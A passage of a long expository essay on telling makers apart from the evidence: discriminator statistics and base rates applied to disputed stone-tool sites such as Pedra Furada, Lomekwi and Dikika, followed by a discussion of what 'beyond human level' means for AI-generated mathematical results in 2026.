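Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare discriminators when one class is rare, whether in archaeology or in screening for chess cheats. In the example, the discriminator is wrong 17% of the time, while someone who ignored it and put every artifact within the band would be wrong only 5% of the time. But that person would never find an artifact that exceeds the band. The discriminator is still useful because an artifact it flags is four times as likely to exceed the band as one picked at random.

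The program classified 78% of the cut marks on bones and 30% of the trampling marks as cut marks, so a cut-mark classification favours cutting over trampling by a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 to 1. If tools made only 5% of the marks at a site and trampling made the rest, a mark classified as a cut mark would have about a 12% chance of being one. Keevil and colleagues' program gives a probability for each mark, but it assumes that all four causes are equally common. Its users should adjust for that at a site with heavy trampling, such as a waterhole.

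The base rate can be very low for small objects. *Machine Learning–Based Identification of Lithic Microdebitage* describes programs for finding tiny knapping chips in soil. The data were 5,299 particles from experimental knapping and 73,313 from an archaeological soil sample. Chips from the experiment made up about 7% of the particles, but that share reflects how much of each the researchers collected, not how common chips are in soil. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a soil sample of that size contains 100 chips, and a program finds them all but also flags 1% of the other particles. It would flag about 730 ordinary particles, and only 12% of the flagged particles would be chips.

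An archaeologist rarely knows the base rate at a disputed site, because it is much of what is in dispute. The archaeologist can still give the result for a range of base rates, or work out how strong the evidence would have to be. To be 95% sure that an artifact is above the band when the base rate is 5%, we need a likelihood ratio of 361. A discriminator that detects 83% of above-band artifacts reaches that ratio only if it flags no more than about one in 430 within-band artifacts. By the shortcut for runs without a failure, showing this would take about 1,300 within-band artifacts with no false positives. None of the tests above used nearly that many items from one class.

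### The lowest error anyone can reach

Better experts and larger programs can reduce the errors only up to a point, because makers of different ability sometimes produce pieces with the same features. If a monkey's flake and a hominin's flake have identical measurements, no discriminator that uses only those measurements can classify both correctly.

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a within-band artifact has features *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the same for an above-band artifact. The *total variation distance* between the two classes is

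TV = ½ · Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible features (for continuous measurements it becomes an integral). TV is 0 when the classes have the same distribution, and 1 when they have no features in common. It is also the largest gap one can find between the two classes in how often they fall into any chosen set of features.

The limit follows in a few steps.

1. A discriminator judges artifacts with some features to be above the band and all the rest to be within it. Call the first set of features *A*.
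2. It is wrong about a share *P*(*A*) of the within-band artifacts and a share 1 − *Q*(*A*) of the above-band ones.
3. If the two classes are equally common, its error rate is ½ · *P*(*A*) + ½ · (1 − *Q*(*A*)), which equals ½ · (1 − [*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)]).
4. The difference in square brackets can't exceed TV, so the error rate can't be lower than **(1 − TV)/2**.

A discriminator reaches this limit by choosing whichever class makes the features more probable.

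In the earlier invented example, 30% of hominin flakes and 3% of monkey flakes have faceted platforms. TV is 0.27, so the lowest possible error from this feature alone is 36.5%. A faceted platform on a single flake is strong evidence of a hominin maker, with a likelihood ratio of 10. TV is still low because it measures how well the feature separates the two groups across all flakes, and most hominin flakes don't have a faceted platform.

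The limit applies only to the features measured. Measuring another feature, such as the wear on an edge, may raise TV and lower the limit. When TV is 0, the best possible error is 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and the two classes are equifinal with respect to those features.

### Many pieces instead of one

Many measurements roughly follow a normal distribution. If a measurement does so in both classes, with the same spread and with averages one standard deviation apart, TV is about 0.38 and the lowest possible error for a single piece is about 31%.

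If an archaeologist averages 16 independent pieces, all from the same class of maker, the error falls to about 2%. The standard deviation of an average of *n* independent pieces is that of a single piece divided by √*n*, so with 16 pieces the means of the two classes are four of these smaller standard deviations apart. In general, the error is Φ(−√*n*/2), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

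That is a large improvement from a feature that is nearly useless on one piece, and it is why Barnes needed a whole collection of angles. But the calculation assumes that the pieces are independent, and they often aren't. Flakes from one core share its flaws and shape, and flakes from one knapper share a habit of striking, so sixteen flakes from a single core may all have a steep angle for the same reason.

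If every pair of pieces has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* pieces provide only as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so even a modest correlation can greatly weaken the evidence.

| Pieces | Error if independent | Error with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 16% | 21% |
| 16 | 2% | 16% |
| 64 | 0.003% | 14% |

With a correlation of 0.2 between pieces, no number of them provides more information than five independent ones, and the error never falls below about 13%. Collecting flakes from more cores and more knappers lowers this limit. Sixteen flakes from 16 unrelated cores provide much more information than 1,000 flakes from a single core.

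Dependence can also make a discriminator look far better than it is. Yezzi-Woodley and colleagues demonstrated this by inventing 200 bone fragments with seven breaks each, giving them random measurements, and randomly assigning each fragment to one of two classes. Because there was nothing to learn, any program's true accuracy was 50%.

The team first divided the breaks at random into a training set and a test set, so breaks from the same fragment usually ended up in both. Two of the six programs scored 100%. All seven breaks of a fragment shared its measurements and its label, so a program could memorise the fragment during training and recognise it in the test. When the team instead kept all the breaks from a fragment in the same set, every program scored between 49% and 51%.

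The problem also affects real data. Yezzi-Woodley and colleagues reanalysed a study of broken bones by Moclán and colleagues, which had split its sample by breaks and reported up to 99% accuracy for some subsets. After they dropped the measurements shared by breaks from the same fragment, along with some faulty ones, accuracy for the three classes fell to 54–58%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the dropped measurements may have contained real information, and nobody can tell how much without labels for the fragments.

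The same caution applies, less strongly, to the accuracy Keevil and colleagues report. A machine made 207 of their cut marks and two butchers made another 111, and the team appears to have split the data by individual mark rather than by butcher. The program may therefore do worse on marks by a butcher who isn't in its training data. A stricter test would train the program on all the marks except one butcher's, test it on those, and repeat this for each butcher.

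### A minority in a mixed assemblage

Averages also help less when an assemblage has more than one maker. Suppose that 90 of 100 flakes come from within the band and ten from above it, and the averages of the two classes are again one standard deviation apart. The ten flakes raise the average of the whole set by only a tenth of a standard deviation. That is also about how much the average of 100 flakes varies by chance. Telling the mixed assemblage from a pure one by its average is therefore about as hard as classifying a single flake, with an error of about 31%. (The macaque flakes in the resampling test benefited from the same dilution.)

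It can be more useful to estimate the size of the minority. If a discriminator detects a share *d* of above-band artifacts, wrongly flags a share *w* of the others, and flags a share *f* of the whole assemblage, then the base rate there is

*π* = (*f* − *w*) / (*d* − *w*).

Suppose the discriminator has the invented rates of 83% and 17% and flags 23% of the flakes at a site. The formula gives a base rate of 9%. That estimate can be right even though nobody can tell which of the flagged flakes exceed the band.

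The estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If that rate is 20% on the local stone instead of 17%, the estimate drops to 5%. At 23% it drops to zero, and the whole apparent minority consists of errors. I think this is a strong reason to measure the rate on local stone rather than borrow it from another site.

### Where to set the threshold

A probability doesn't settle what to do. That depends also on how bad each error would be. Let *C*₁ be the cost of a false positive, *C*₂ the cost of a false negative, and *p* the probability that the artifact exceeds the band. Calling it above the band has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) · *C*₁, and calling it within the band has an expected cost of *p* · *C*₂. The first is lower when

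*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

Suppose an archaeologist wants to announce the oldest tool on a continent and thinks a false announcement would be nine times as bad as a missed discovery. The threshold for announcing it is then 90%. If the archaeologist is only choosing flakes to examine under the microscope, missing a real tool may be nine times as bad as wasting an hour, and the threshold is 10%. The flagged artifact in the worked example has a 20% chance of being a real tool, which is high enough to justify examining it but not announcing it.

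With a base rate of 5%, the announcement requires a likelihood ratio above 171, and the closer look requires one just above 2. You can often make a discriminator stricter, but it will then miss more above-band pieces. For the two bell curves one standard deviation apart, a cutoff halfway between the averages misclassifies 31% of each group. Moving the cutoff to two standard deviations above the within-band average reduces false positives to about 2% but misses 84% of the above-band pieces.

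People will disagree about how serious each kind of error is, and measuring the stones can't settle that. But if an archaeologist states the threshold and the reasons for it, others can apply their own thresholds. It also helps to set the threshold before looking at the disputed piece, because an archaeologist who has already seen it may be tempted to choose one that the piece just passes.

### When to answer "undetermined"

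A discriminator doesn't have to choose a class every time. Let *u* be the cost of leaving a piece undetermined, for example because someone will have to examine it again. "Undetermined" is the best answer when both other answers would cost more on average, which is when

*u* / *C*₂ < *p* < 1 − *u* / *C*₁.

Suppose the penalty is 10 for a false positive, 2 for a false negative and 0.2 for an undetermined piece. The archaeologist should then answer "within" when the probability that the maker exceeded the level is below 10%, "above" when it is over 98%, and "undetermined" in between. If the penalty for "undetermined" is high enough, the middle range disappears and it is better to always choose "within" or "above".

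Archaeologists do use the third answer. At Fatandi V in Senegal, a site from around the end of the last Ice Age, excavators sorted 729 stones longer than two centimetres. *New data on settlement and environment at the Pleistocene/Holocene boundary* reports that 406 had definite traces of knapping, 118 were natural and 205 were uncertain. The local blocks were full of cracks and could have split during knapping without leaving clear marks. So if the definite classifications are right, people had knapped between 56 and 84% of the stones, a range that would have been hidden if every stone had been forced into one of two classes.

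Undetermined pieces make accuracy harder to compare, because a discriminator can raise its score by skipping the difficult ones. In the test by Rots and colleagues, one analyst gave no answer for five of the 30 flakes and was right about 15 of the other 25, which is 60% of the answers but half of the flakes. An accuracy figure should therefore be reported with the number of pieces the discriminator left undetermined.

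An expert's feeling of certainty can't replace a measured probability, either. The analysts in that test rated their confidence from 0 to 4, where 4 meant certain. On first inspection, one analyst was certain about ten flakes but right about only seven of them, or 70%. The three errors were all unused flakes that the analyst judged to be used. The same analyst was right about only eight of the 18 less confident answers, so the ratings were somewhat informative.

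A piece can also fit none of the known makers. With the same two bell curves, averaging 0 and 1, a stone that measures 8 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1,800 to 1 in favour of the above-band class. But it lies seven standard deviations from that class's average, where such stones should practically never occur. Something that is in neither reference collection probably made it, or someone wrote down the wrong number. A discriminator should therefore also check whether the piece is at all typical of the winning class, and leave it undetermined if it isn't.

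## Add evidence from the surroundings: disputed stone-tool sites

When archaeologists can't tell who made a flake from the flake itself, they can look at where it was found. The stone may come from a distant source, the bones beside it may have cut marks, or the area may have had no animals that break stones. Such evidence usually makes some possible makers less likely but barely changes the likelihood of others.

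| Evidence | Explanation it weakens | What else could account for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone from elsewhere | Rockfall or other local breakage | A flood, or an animal that carries stones |
| A preference for certain rocks or sizes | Natural breakage | Water that sorts stones, an animal that chooses its hammers, or an excavator who keeps only some stones |
| Cut marks on bones | Flakes that nobody wanted | Trampling or teeth |
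| Wear on a sharp edge | Flakes that nobody used | Movement in the ground, or handling after excavation |
| Fossils of a possible maker | The view that this maker was absent | Another species made the tools |
| No sign of stone-breaking animals | By-products of animals | The animals' remains decayed |

Suppose, with invented figures, that an archaeologist thinks there is a 90% chance that rockfall broke some cobbles and a 10% chance that people did. The cobbles are then found to lie deep inside a rock shelter. Cobbles broken by people would end up there 80% of the time, and cobbles broken by rockfall only 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that people broke them rises to 82%. Now suppose that monkeys could also have broken them, and that the initial chances are 10% for monkeys, 10% for people and 80% for rockfall. If cobbles broken by monkeys would end up there 50% of the time, the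 same discovery raises the chance that people broke them to only 55%, and the chance that monkeys did to 34%.

Something similar happened at Pedra Furada in Brazil. The excavators had spent decades arguing against rockfall when the capuchins became a serious alternative.

### Pedra Furada and the falling cobbles

Boqueirão da Pedra Furada is a rock shelter in the Serra da Capivara park, where the capuchins break stones. Niède Guidon and Fabio Parenti excavated about 700 square metres of it between 1978 and 1988. They found flaked cobbles, charcoal and piles of stones in layers that they dated to well over 20,000 years ago, long before the Clovis culture. Eric Boëda's team later dug there and at Vale da Pedra Furada, an open-air site nearby. The team concluded in *A new late Pleistocene archaeological sequence in South America* that people had lived in the region more than 20,000 years ago.

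Critics mainly question whether people had anything to do with the stones, rather than how old the layers are. Borrero (2016), who discussed the most disputed early sites in South America, saw no important problems with the dates in this region.

Waterfalls carry quartz and quartzite cobbles down from a bed at the top of the cliff above the shelter, and some break when they land. The archaeologist James Adovasio thinks the supposed tools are cobbles that broke in this way.

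In *Genesis and taphonomy of the archaeological layers of Pedra Furada rock-shelter, Brazil*, Parenti, Cannell and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the excavated pieces with cobbles from a heap below one of the waterfalls, where they assumed that only natural forces had broken the stones. Of the broken cobbles in the heap, 81.2% had a single flake scar, and none had more than four. Only about 5% of the excavated cores had a single scar.

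The comparison has a serious weakness, because the excavators kept only stones that looked like artifacts. During the 1987–88 season, a cobble had to have at least one clear, concave scar with a visible point of impact. Stones with several scars were more likely to pass, so some of the difference must come from the selection. But selection could turn a natural heap with 81% single-scar cobbles into a collection with 5% only if the excavators were about 80 times as likely to keep a cobble with several scars as one with a single scar. That seems unlikely, though nobody can check it without a count of the stones they threw away.

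The positions of the stones are better evidence against rockfall. One 22-centimetre cobble lay inside the shelter among much finer sediment, with no sign of a stream that could have carried it there. Parenti and colleagues also describe a pile of 515 cobbles and 102 sandstone blocks beside a dark, round patch of charcoal. The pile lay well inside the shelter and sloped the opposite way from the heap of fallen stones outside. The charcoal's radiocarbon age is about 19,300 years, which corresponds to a greater age in calendar years.

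They also argue that water did not sort the pile, because a stone's size correlated only weakly (0.49) with its distance from the waterfall. A correlation of 0.49 is not that weak, since distance would account for about a quarter of the variation in size. This argument is therefore less convincing than the one from the pile's position.

Even if rockfall can't explain where the stones lay, people may not have put them there. Parenti and colleagues acknowledge that another animal might have moved the large cobble.

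### The case for capuchins

Agustín Agnolín, an archaeologist, and Federico Agnolín, a palaeontologist, argued in 2022 that the animal was a capuchin. They compared images of the published finds with the stones that capuchins use today and found no difference. Their employer, the Argentine research council CONICET, announced the result in *Scientists prove that tools attributed to ancient humans were made by ancestors*. The Agnolíns were more cautious in the paper itself, writing that the sites "may not be human-derived but may belong to capuchin monkeys" (quoted in Taub, 2023, *Stone Age Tools In Brazil May Actually Have Been Made By Monkeys*).

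Besides the resemblance, they give several reasons to doubt that people were there:

- All the stone is local.
- The cobbles are flaked on one face only.
- The technology did not change over thousands of years.
- There are no hearths, food remains, art or human bones.

The old layers apparently contain only local stone. Stone from a distant source would be hard to attribute to rockfall or monkeys, but people who live beside a heap of good cobbles have little reason to fetch any, so its absence is only moderate evidence against human makers.

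The claim that the cobbles are all unifacial conflicts with the excavators' own classification. Pérez-Balarezo, Daltrini and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Multi-Proxy Lithic Analysis from Pedra Furada 1, Northeastern Brazil*, list 178 pieces from the shelter's oldest phase, 60,000 to 30,000 years ago, including 23 cobbles flaked on one face and 17 flaked on both. Flaking on both faces does not prove a human maker, though, since every stone in the random knapping experiment became bifacial at some point.

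The missing bones are weak evidence, because acid soil has destroyed those in the old layers. The sites with good preservation are elsewhere in the region and contain few monkey remains of any kind. Parenti and colleagues report one monkey tooth, from a howler, and no capuchins among more than 7,000 animal remains from 12 fossil sites.

The lack of capuchin fossils isn't strong evidence that capuchins didn't live there. If they had been as likely as howlers to leave a fossil, we would expect about one capuchin fossil in the collection, with a 37% chance of finding none. But the Agnolíns' explanation requires capuchins, or a relative with the same habits, to have lived there tens of thousands of years ago, and nobody has shown that they did.

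The two sides also disagree about hearths. Parenti and colleagues interpret several patches of charcoal ringed by stones as fireplaces, while the Agnolíns say the sites have no hearths. A hearth would be strong evidence against both the rockfall and monkey explanations, since neither rockfall nor monkeys make fires. But a natural bush fire could also have left charcoal, so charcoal alone doesn't establish that there was a hearth.

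In *Questioning the Anthropic Nature of Pedra Furada and the Piauí Sites*, Yan Axel Gómez Coutouly reviews the region's many publications and concludes only that the human origin of the oldest pieces "has not been demonstrated". That conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that monkeys made them, because it doesn't require evidence for any particular maker.

### Three thousand years of capuchin tools

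In the same valley, archaeologists have also excavated a site where capuchins still crack cashew nuts (Falótico, Proffitt and colleagues, 2019, *Three thousand years of wild capuchin stone tool use*). They dug 67 square metres and collected all 1,699 stones longer than two centimetres, whether or not these looked like tools. Six analysts examined the stones and counted a piece as a capuchin tool only if all six agreed. They identified 122 tools from four periods. The oldest are between about 2,400 and 3,000 years old.

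*These monkeys are 3,000 years into their own 'Stone Age'* (Greshko, 2019) reports that the 3,000-year-old capuchin site is the oldest known non-human site of its kind outside Africa. Chimpanzee tools from Ivory Coast go back about 4,300 years. Both dates are far more recent than the 20,000 to 50,000 years at Pedra Furada. The capuchin date is a minimum, since capuchins may have used stones long before they left these, but the Agnolíns have to assume a habit many times older than anyone has documented.

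The site also shows that monkeys can produce three of the usual kinds of evidence from the setting that an archaeologist might take as signs of people: transport of stone, selection of stone and repeated use of a place. The nearest source of stone is a stream bed about 25 metres away, so the capuchins must have carried stones in. They also selected them, since their hammers were significantly larger than the natural stones nearby. Capuchins returned to the spot, or kept using it, over some 450 generations.

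Change over time doesn't distinguish human tools from monkey tools either. Boëda thinks that changes in the tools at Vale da Pedra Furada indicate that people made them, and the Agnolíns think that a lack of change at Pedra Furada indicates that monkeys did. Neither argument seems strong. Capuchin tools changed over 3,000 years, from small, heavily battered hammers, probably used to pound small seeds, to larger ones, whereas Oldowan tools changed very little over most of a million years.

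Falótico and colleagues ruled out people at the capuchin site partly because it had no worked cores, flakes, retouched pieces, pottery or concentrated burning. At Pedra Furada, by contrast, Parenti and colleagues report cores, flakes and retouched pieces from the old layers. They found no hammerstone with the concentrated battering that capuchins leave, and none of the pitted hollows that nut cracking makes in an anvil.

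The lack of any clear hammer is a good reason to doubt that capuchins produced these pieces by cracking nuts in the shelter, because capuchins who strike stone on stone batter their hammers as well as leaving flakes. But people who knap with stone also need hammers. A knapper's hammer may be less battered than a capuchin's, or its owner may have taken it away, but the lack of a clear example is still awkward for the excavators, since rockfall is the only one of the three explanations that needs no hammer.

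Parenti and colleagues also point out that the excavated cores are two or three times as heavy as the capuchins' pieces, and the flakes three or four times as heavy. Size is a poor guide to the maker when the rock differs, as the large flakes from Fazenda Matos showed, but both of these collections come from cobbles of the same region. The difference is therefore some evidence that the makers were different. It would be stronger evidence if the excavators had kept every broken stone, because people who pick out artifacts by eye may overlook small ones.

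Parenti and colleagues concede that monkeys may have made part of the collection, and that no one can tell who made any individual simple piece. They still attribute the more elaborate pieces to people, partly because no one had seen wild monkeys retouch or use flakes. The possibly retouched flake from Fazenda Matos has since weakened that reason a little.

### Complexity and wear

Boëda had answered the comparison with capuchins in 2016, before the Agnolíns made theirs. He told Scientific American that the artifacts were far more complex and varied than the capuchins' "mere splinters", and that they had traces of use on meat and plants.

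His team's most striking example is a sandstone plate from Vale da Pedra Furada. Boëda, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *24.0 kyr cal BP stone artefact from Vale da Pedra Furada, Piauí*, describe it as a six-sided slab 21 centimetres long and 3 centimetres thick, from a layer about 24,000 years old. Some scars along its edge are worn smooth and others are fresh. From these differences they reconstruct five stages of work: choosing a suitable slab, trimming it, repairing it, cutting a row of large notches and adding two more from the other side. They think the narrow end may have fitted into a handle. Under the microscope, one edge has grooves that suggest contact with something hard.

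It is difficult to imagine a capuchin producing this slab while pounding nuts, but natural damage is harder to rule out. The site lies among blocks that fell from the cliff, and similar sandstone crops out about 100 metres away and more than 30 metres above the valley floor. A slab that fell and then lost chips at long intervals would also have both worn and fresh scars. Flakes from the large notches would have shown that someone cut the notches on the spot, but Boëda and colleagues found none. The slab was also exceptional among 2,200 pieces from the same layer, so we have to weigh its odd shape against the number of stones they could have singled out.

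Wear from cutting would be more useful evidence than a stone's shape, because it counts against both rockfall and monkeys. Pounding and digging also leave wear, so the kind of wear matters. Hawks, in *Looking at the traces of wear on tools used by capuchin monkeys*, summarises work by Adrián Arroyo and colleagues, who found that different capuchin activities leave different traces. An archaeologist can therefore compare a disputed edge with known capuchin wear. If the edge instead matches one used to slice meat, a monkey is much less likely to have used it.

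Pérez-Balarezo and colleagues, who cite the Agnolíns among the sceptics, looked for such traces on four pieces from the oldest phase of Pedra Furada. They used 3D scans and also microscope photographs from 2004, and concluded that people shaped all four pieces and probably used some of them for cutting.

The evidence seems too weak to justify that confidence. One of the four pieces has a single scar that they attribute to a person, but most of the naturally broken cobbles below the waterfall also have a single scar. Their summary lists wear on three pieces, but elsewhere they write that the microscope showed no sign of use on one of them. Some photographs show grease, probably from handling. They also knew which pieces they were examining. The blind test by Rots and colleagues showed that analysts can mistake unused flakes for used ones, so a report of wear needs a comparison with unused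 stones from the same ground.

Pérez-Balarezo and colleagues acknowledge that four pieces make up only 0.6% of the shelter's Pleistocene collection and that future work should include naturally broken stones and flakes made by capuchin monkeys.

### Why the early African sites are more secure

Hélène Roche, an archaeologist at Paris-Nanterre University, wrote the commentary accompanying the 2016 capuchin study. Scientific American reports that she argued the monkeys' flakes should not cast doubt on who made the early African tools. Of the hundreds of these assemblages that archaeologists have studied, many were found with fossils of human ancestors and with cut-marked bones, which show what the tools were for. But Roche thought the finds at Pedra Furada might need another look.

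Roche's argument is convincing for the sites that have this evidence. Cut marks are especially useful, because they show that someone wanted a sharp edge. A monkey that cracks nuts beside a carcass leaves flakes and bones together, but no cuts where the meat was attached.

The argument doesn't automatically apply to sites without such evidence. Wil Roebroeks, an archaeologist at Leiden University, told the magazine that "we have no clue" who made the tools at Lomekwi in Kenya and Gona in Ethiopia, two of the oldest sites. Sites with secure evidence of hominin toolmaking make a hominin maker more plausible at Lomekwi and Gona, but those sites are later or in different places.

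Even at a secure site, cut marks show only that someone used some sharp stones. Other flakes there may still be by-products of nut cracking.

Fossils are weaker evidence than cut marks. A fossil found beside tools is evidence that its species made them only to the extent that the fossil would be less likely to be there if another species had made them. Where two hominin species lived side by side, a member of one could have died near the other's tools, and the toolmakers may even have eaten it. The presumed maker at Olduvai could therefore change when another fossil was found nearby.

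### Lomekwi and Dikika

The main dispute about Lomekwi is whether the stones belong to the layer used to date them. The excavators dated the sediment to 3.3 million years ago using layers of volcanic ash and reversals of the Earth's magnetic field recorded in the rock. That date applies to a stone only if it was in the sediment when the layer formed. Many of the pieces lay on the surface or in loose material on a slope, where stones of different ages can mix. Critics also question whether the excavated pieces were embedded in the old sediment, though the excavators maintain that they were.

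If the critics are right, the stones could still be hominin tools, but from a much later time. Better evidence of flaking would not answer this objection, because a later toolmaker would leave the same marks. The capuchins raise the separate question of whether a hominin made the pieces at all. Harmand replies that the Lomekwi pieces are much larger than the capuchins', which is evidence against a small monkey but weaker evidence against an extinct ape.

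Researchers found marked bones at Dikika in Ethiopia but no stone tools beside them, whereas Lomekwi has flaked stones but no butchered bones to show their use. The researchers who described the 3.4-million-year-old Dikika bones believe that hominins cut off meat and smashed the bones for marrow. If so, hominins were using sharp stones before the oldest known stone tools were made, though they may have picked up naturally sharp ones.

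Critics have proposed two other causes. When a heavy animal steps on a bone, sand or gravel can scratch it in ways that resemble cuts. A crocodile's teeth can leave narrow, V-shaped grooves, and because crocodiles don't gnaw like hyenas, they may leave few other signs of feeding.

Hominins and large hoofed animals lived in the area, and crocodiles live wherever there is enough water. All three were probably present, so the presence of any one of them is hardly evidence that it made the marks. The sediment is more informative, because trampling leaves such marks only if the sediment contains hard grains. Keevil and colleagues' program is too unreliable with cuts from unmodified stones to settle what made them.

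### What could settle each dispute

The case for Lomekwi needs more flaked stones from deep inside undisturbed sediment, between dated layers, with each stone's position recorded so that critics can check it. A surface flake that fitted onto one of those stones would share their age. Cut-marked bones in the same layer would make it much less likely that the stones were flaked by accident. If further digging found the flaked stones only in the loose slope material, the claimed age would lose most of its support.

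The case for stone-tool use at Dikika needs more marked bones, or a sharp stone in the same layer that could not have got there naturally. Researchers could also choose bones from that layer at random and have analysts judge their marks without knowing which ones are in dispute. The test should include marks known to come from crocodiles, trampling and unmodified stones. If similar marks appeared on many ordinary bones, trampling would become the better explanation. A fragment of crocodile tooth in a groove would show that a crocodile made that groove.

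At Pedra Furada, researchers need evidence that distinguishes human activity from both rockfall and capuchins. Stone from a source many kilometres away would provide it, as would human remains in a securely dated old layer. A small patch of ground baked by repeated fires inside the shelter would also be strong evidence of people if the soil around it had not burned. The best evidence that capuchins made the flakes would be battered hammers and pitted anvils in the same layers, together with a capuchin fossil of similar age.

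Archaeologists could also test the stones themselves more fairly, by sorting them without knowing where each one came from. Excavators would keep every stone above a set size, as Falótico and colleagues did, and mix them with cobbles from below the waterfalls and pieces that capuchins broke nearby. The archaeologists may fail to sort them correctly, since Andrew Hemmings of Florida Atlantic University suspects that nobody can tell capuchin pieces from natural breakage. Even so, the result would show how much evidence the stones can provide.

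Robson Bonnichsen, who took the 2004 photographs, had planned to dig an untouched part of the shelter but died before he could begin. According to Pérez-Balarezo and colleagues, about a tenth of the site remains unexcavated.

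## Define "beyond human level" for an AI output

The dispute at Pedra Furada is about who made the stones. With an AI output, people usually know the maker and want to know whether a human could have made the same thing. This resembles the problem of the monkey and the flake, except that humans are now the less able makers. Proffitt and colleagues could say which monkeys they had watched and what rock the monkeys used, but people who call an output "beyond human level" seldom say which humans they mean or how much time those humans get.

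### Six human bands

"Human level" can refer to at least six capability bands:

- *a typical adult*, with no training in the task and a few hours to spend on it
- *a trained expert*, such as a radiologist reading a scan
- *the best person alive* at the task, if anyone knows who that is
- *the best team in a given time*, for example any ten mathematicians with five years
- *everything humans have produced so far*
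- *what humans could produce in principle*, whether or not anyone ever does

An output can be new without being difficult to produce. Almost certainly, nobody has ever multiplied two particular random 20-digit numbers, but a typical adult who can do long multiplication could do it in an afternoon. Conversely, an AI that wrote a play as good as *Hamlet* would surpass nearly every living playwright, but not all earlier human work.

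The body of human work also keeps growing. In 2022 an AI from Google DeepMind broke a 50-year-old record for multiplying small matrices, which are tables of numbers. According to Lifeboat's *DeepMind breaks 50-year math record using AI*, two researchers in Linz, Austria, improved on the new record by one step a week later. The AI had exceeded all previous human work, but not what humans could do with its result and another week.

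The band of outputs that humans could produce in principle needs a time limit, because without one it includes every proof that anyone could write down. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a patient person could write out every possible string in order of length, check each one, and eventually reach the right one. With 100 symbols there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters, so this would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. A more useful version of the band is everything that mathematicians would have found by 2100 without AI, although this refers to a history that will never happen.

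### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A result from late 2026 exceeds some of these bands but not others. The schoolbook way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, *ω*, is the lowest power that any method can reach, give or take an arbitrarily small margin. Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that decades of work had brought the upper bound on *ω* down to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

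On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that *ω* is at most 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers. On 24 November it released a proof that *ω* is exactly 9/4, whatever kind of numbers the matrices contain. The November proof works by contradiction. If some method had an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But such networks can't shrink below a certain size, so no such method exists. Earlier human lower bounds had shown only that the number of multiplications must be at least some constant times *n*², such as 2.5*n*², which is compatible with an exponent of 2.

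People soon re-proved the faster method. Shpilka (2026) had published an account of it, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, by 27 October. Three days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a self-contained proof that builds the method explicitly, whereas OpenAI's argument had only shown that one exists. Other researchers extended the result to all kinds of numbers.

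These proofs don't pass the counterexample test, though, because their authors had seen OpenAI's. Pass isolates and generalises one of OpenAI's constructions. Even knowing only that 9/4 is attainable would have been a large hint, because someone who knows that knows what to aim for and that the effort is worthwhile.

| Band | Faster method (*ω* at most 9/4) | Lower bound (*ω* at least 9/4) |
|---|---|---|
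| A typical adult, in an afternoon | Exceeded | Exceeded |
| Experts, in a month, with OpenAI's paper to read | Not exceeded | Unclear |
| Everything humans had produced before | Exceeded | Exceeded |
| All mathematicians by 2100, without AI | Unknown | Unknown |

### What the product shows and what only its history shows

A *minimum spanning tree* is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). Their algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers already had a random algorithm that was equally fast, and a non-random one that was slower by a factor that stays below five for any network anyone could store. Closing this small gap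 had been an open problem for decades. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent about two years on it, as her husband reports in Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Khanna, Putterman and Song write that an OpenAI model generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked, simplified and clarified the argument.

A reader can establish from the paper alone that the algorithm is correct and fast, but not who thought of it. If the three authors had left out their statement, people would probably have admired the paper as excellent human work. The paper's clarity also reveals little about the AI, because the authors worked on making it clear. The model's raw output would be better evidence of what the model can do.

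The amount of human help can also vary a lot between proofs that look alike. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof, made with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a classic problem about how prime numbers are distributed, and of a more general version of it. By Alpöge's account, Alpöge was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work to the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". By contrast, most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Because Claude had an expert's guidance over months, the Riemann proof is stronger evidence of what Alpöge and Claude can do together than of what Claude can do alone.

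Such histories are testimony from people with an interest in who gets the credit. An AI company gains if readers credit the model with more than it did, while an author may prefer to claim more of the work. Even an honest author may not know whether the model took an idea from an earlier paper. Saved prompts, a count of the failed runs and the model's unedited answers would make a history much easier to trust.

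### A correct proof need not be an unreachable one

Alpöge's proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes four checks:

1. Compile all 175,187 files.
2. List the axioms on which the theorems depend, to make sure that nobody slipped in an extra assumption.
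3. Replay every file through Lean's kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects each step.
4. Repeat the check with a second kernel that other people wrote independently.

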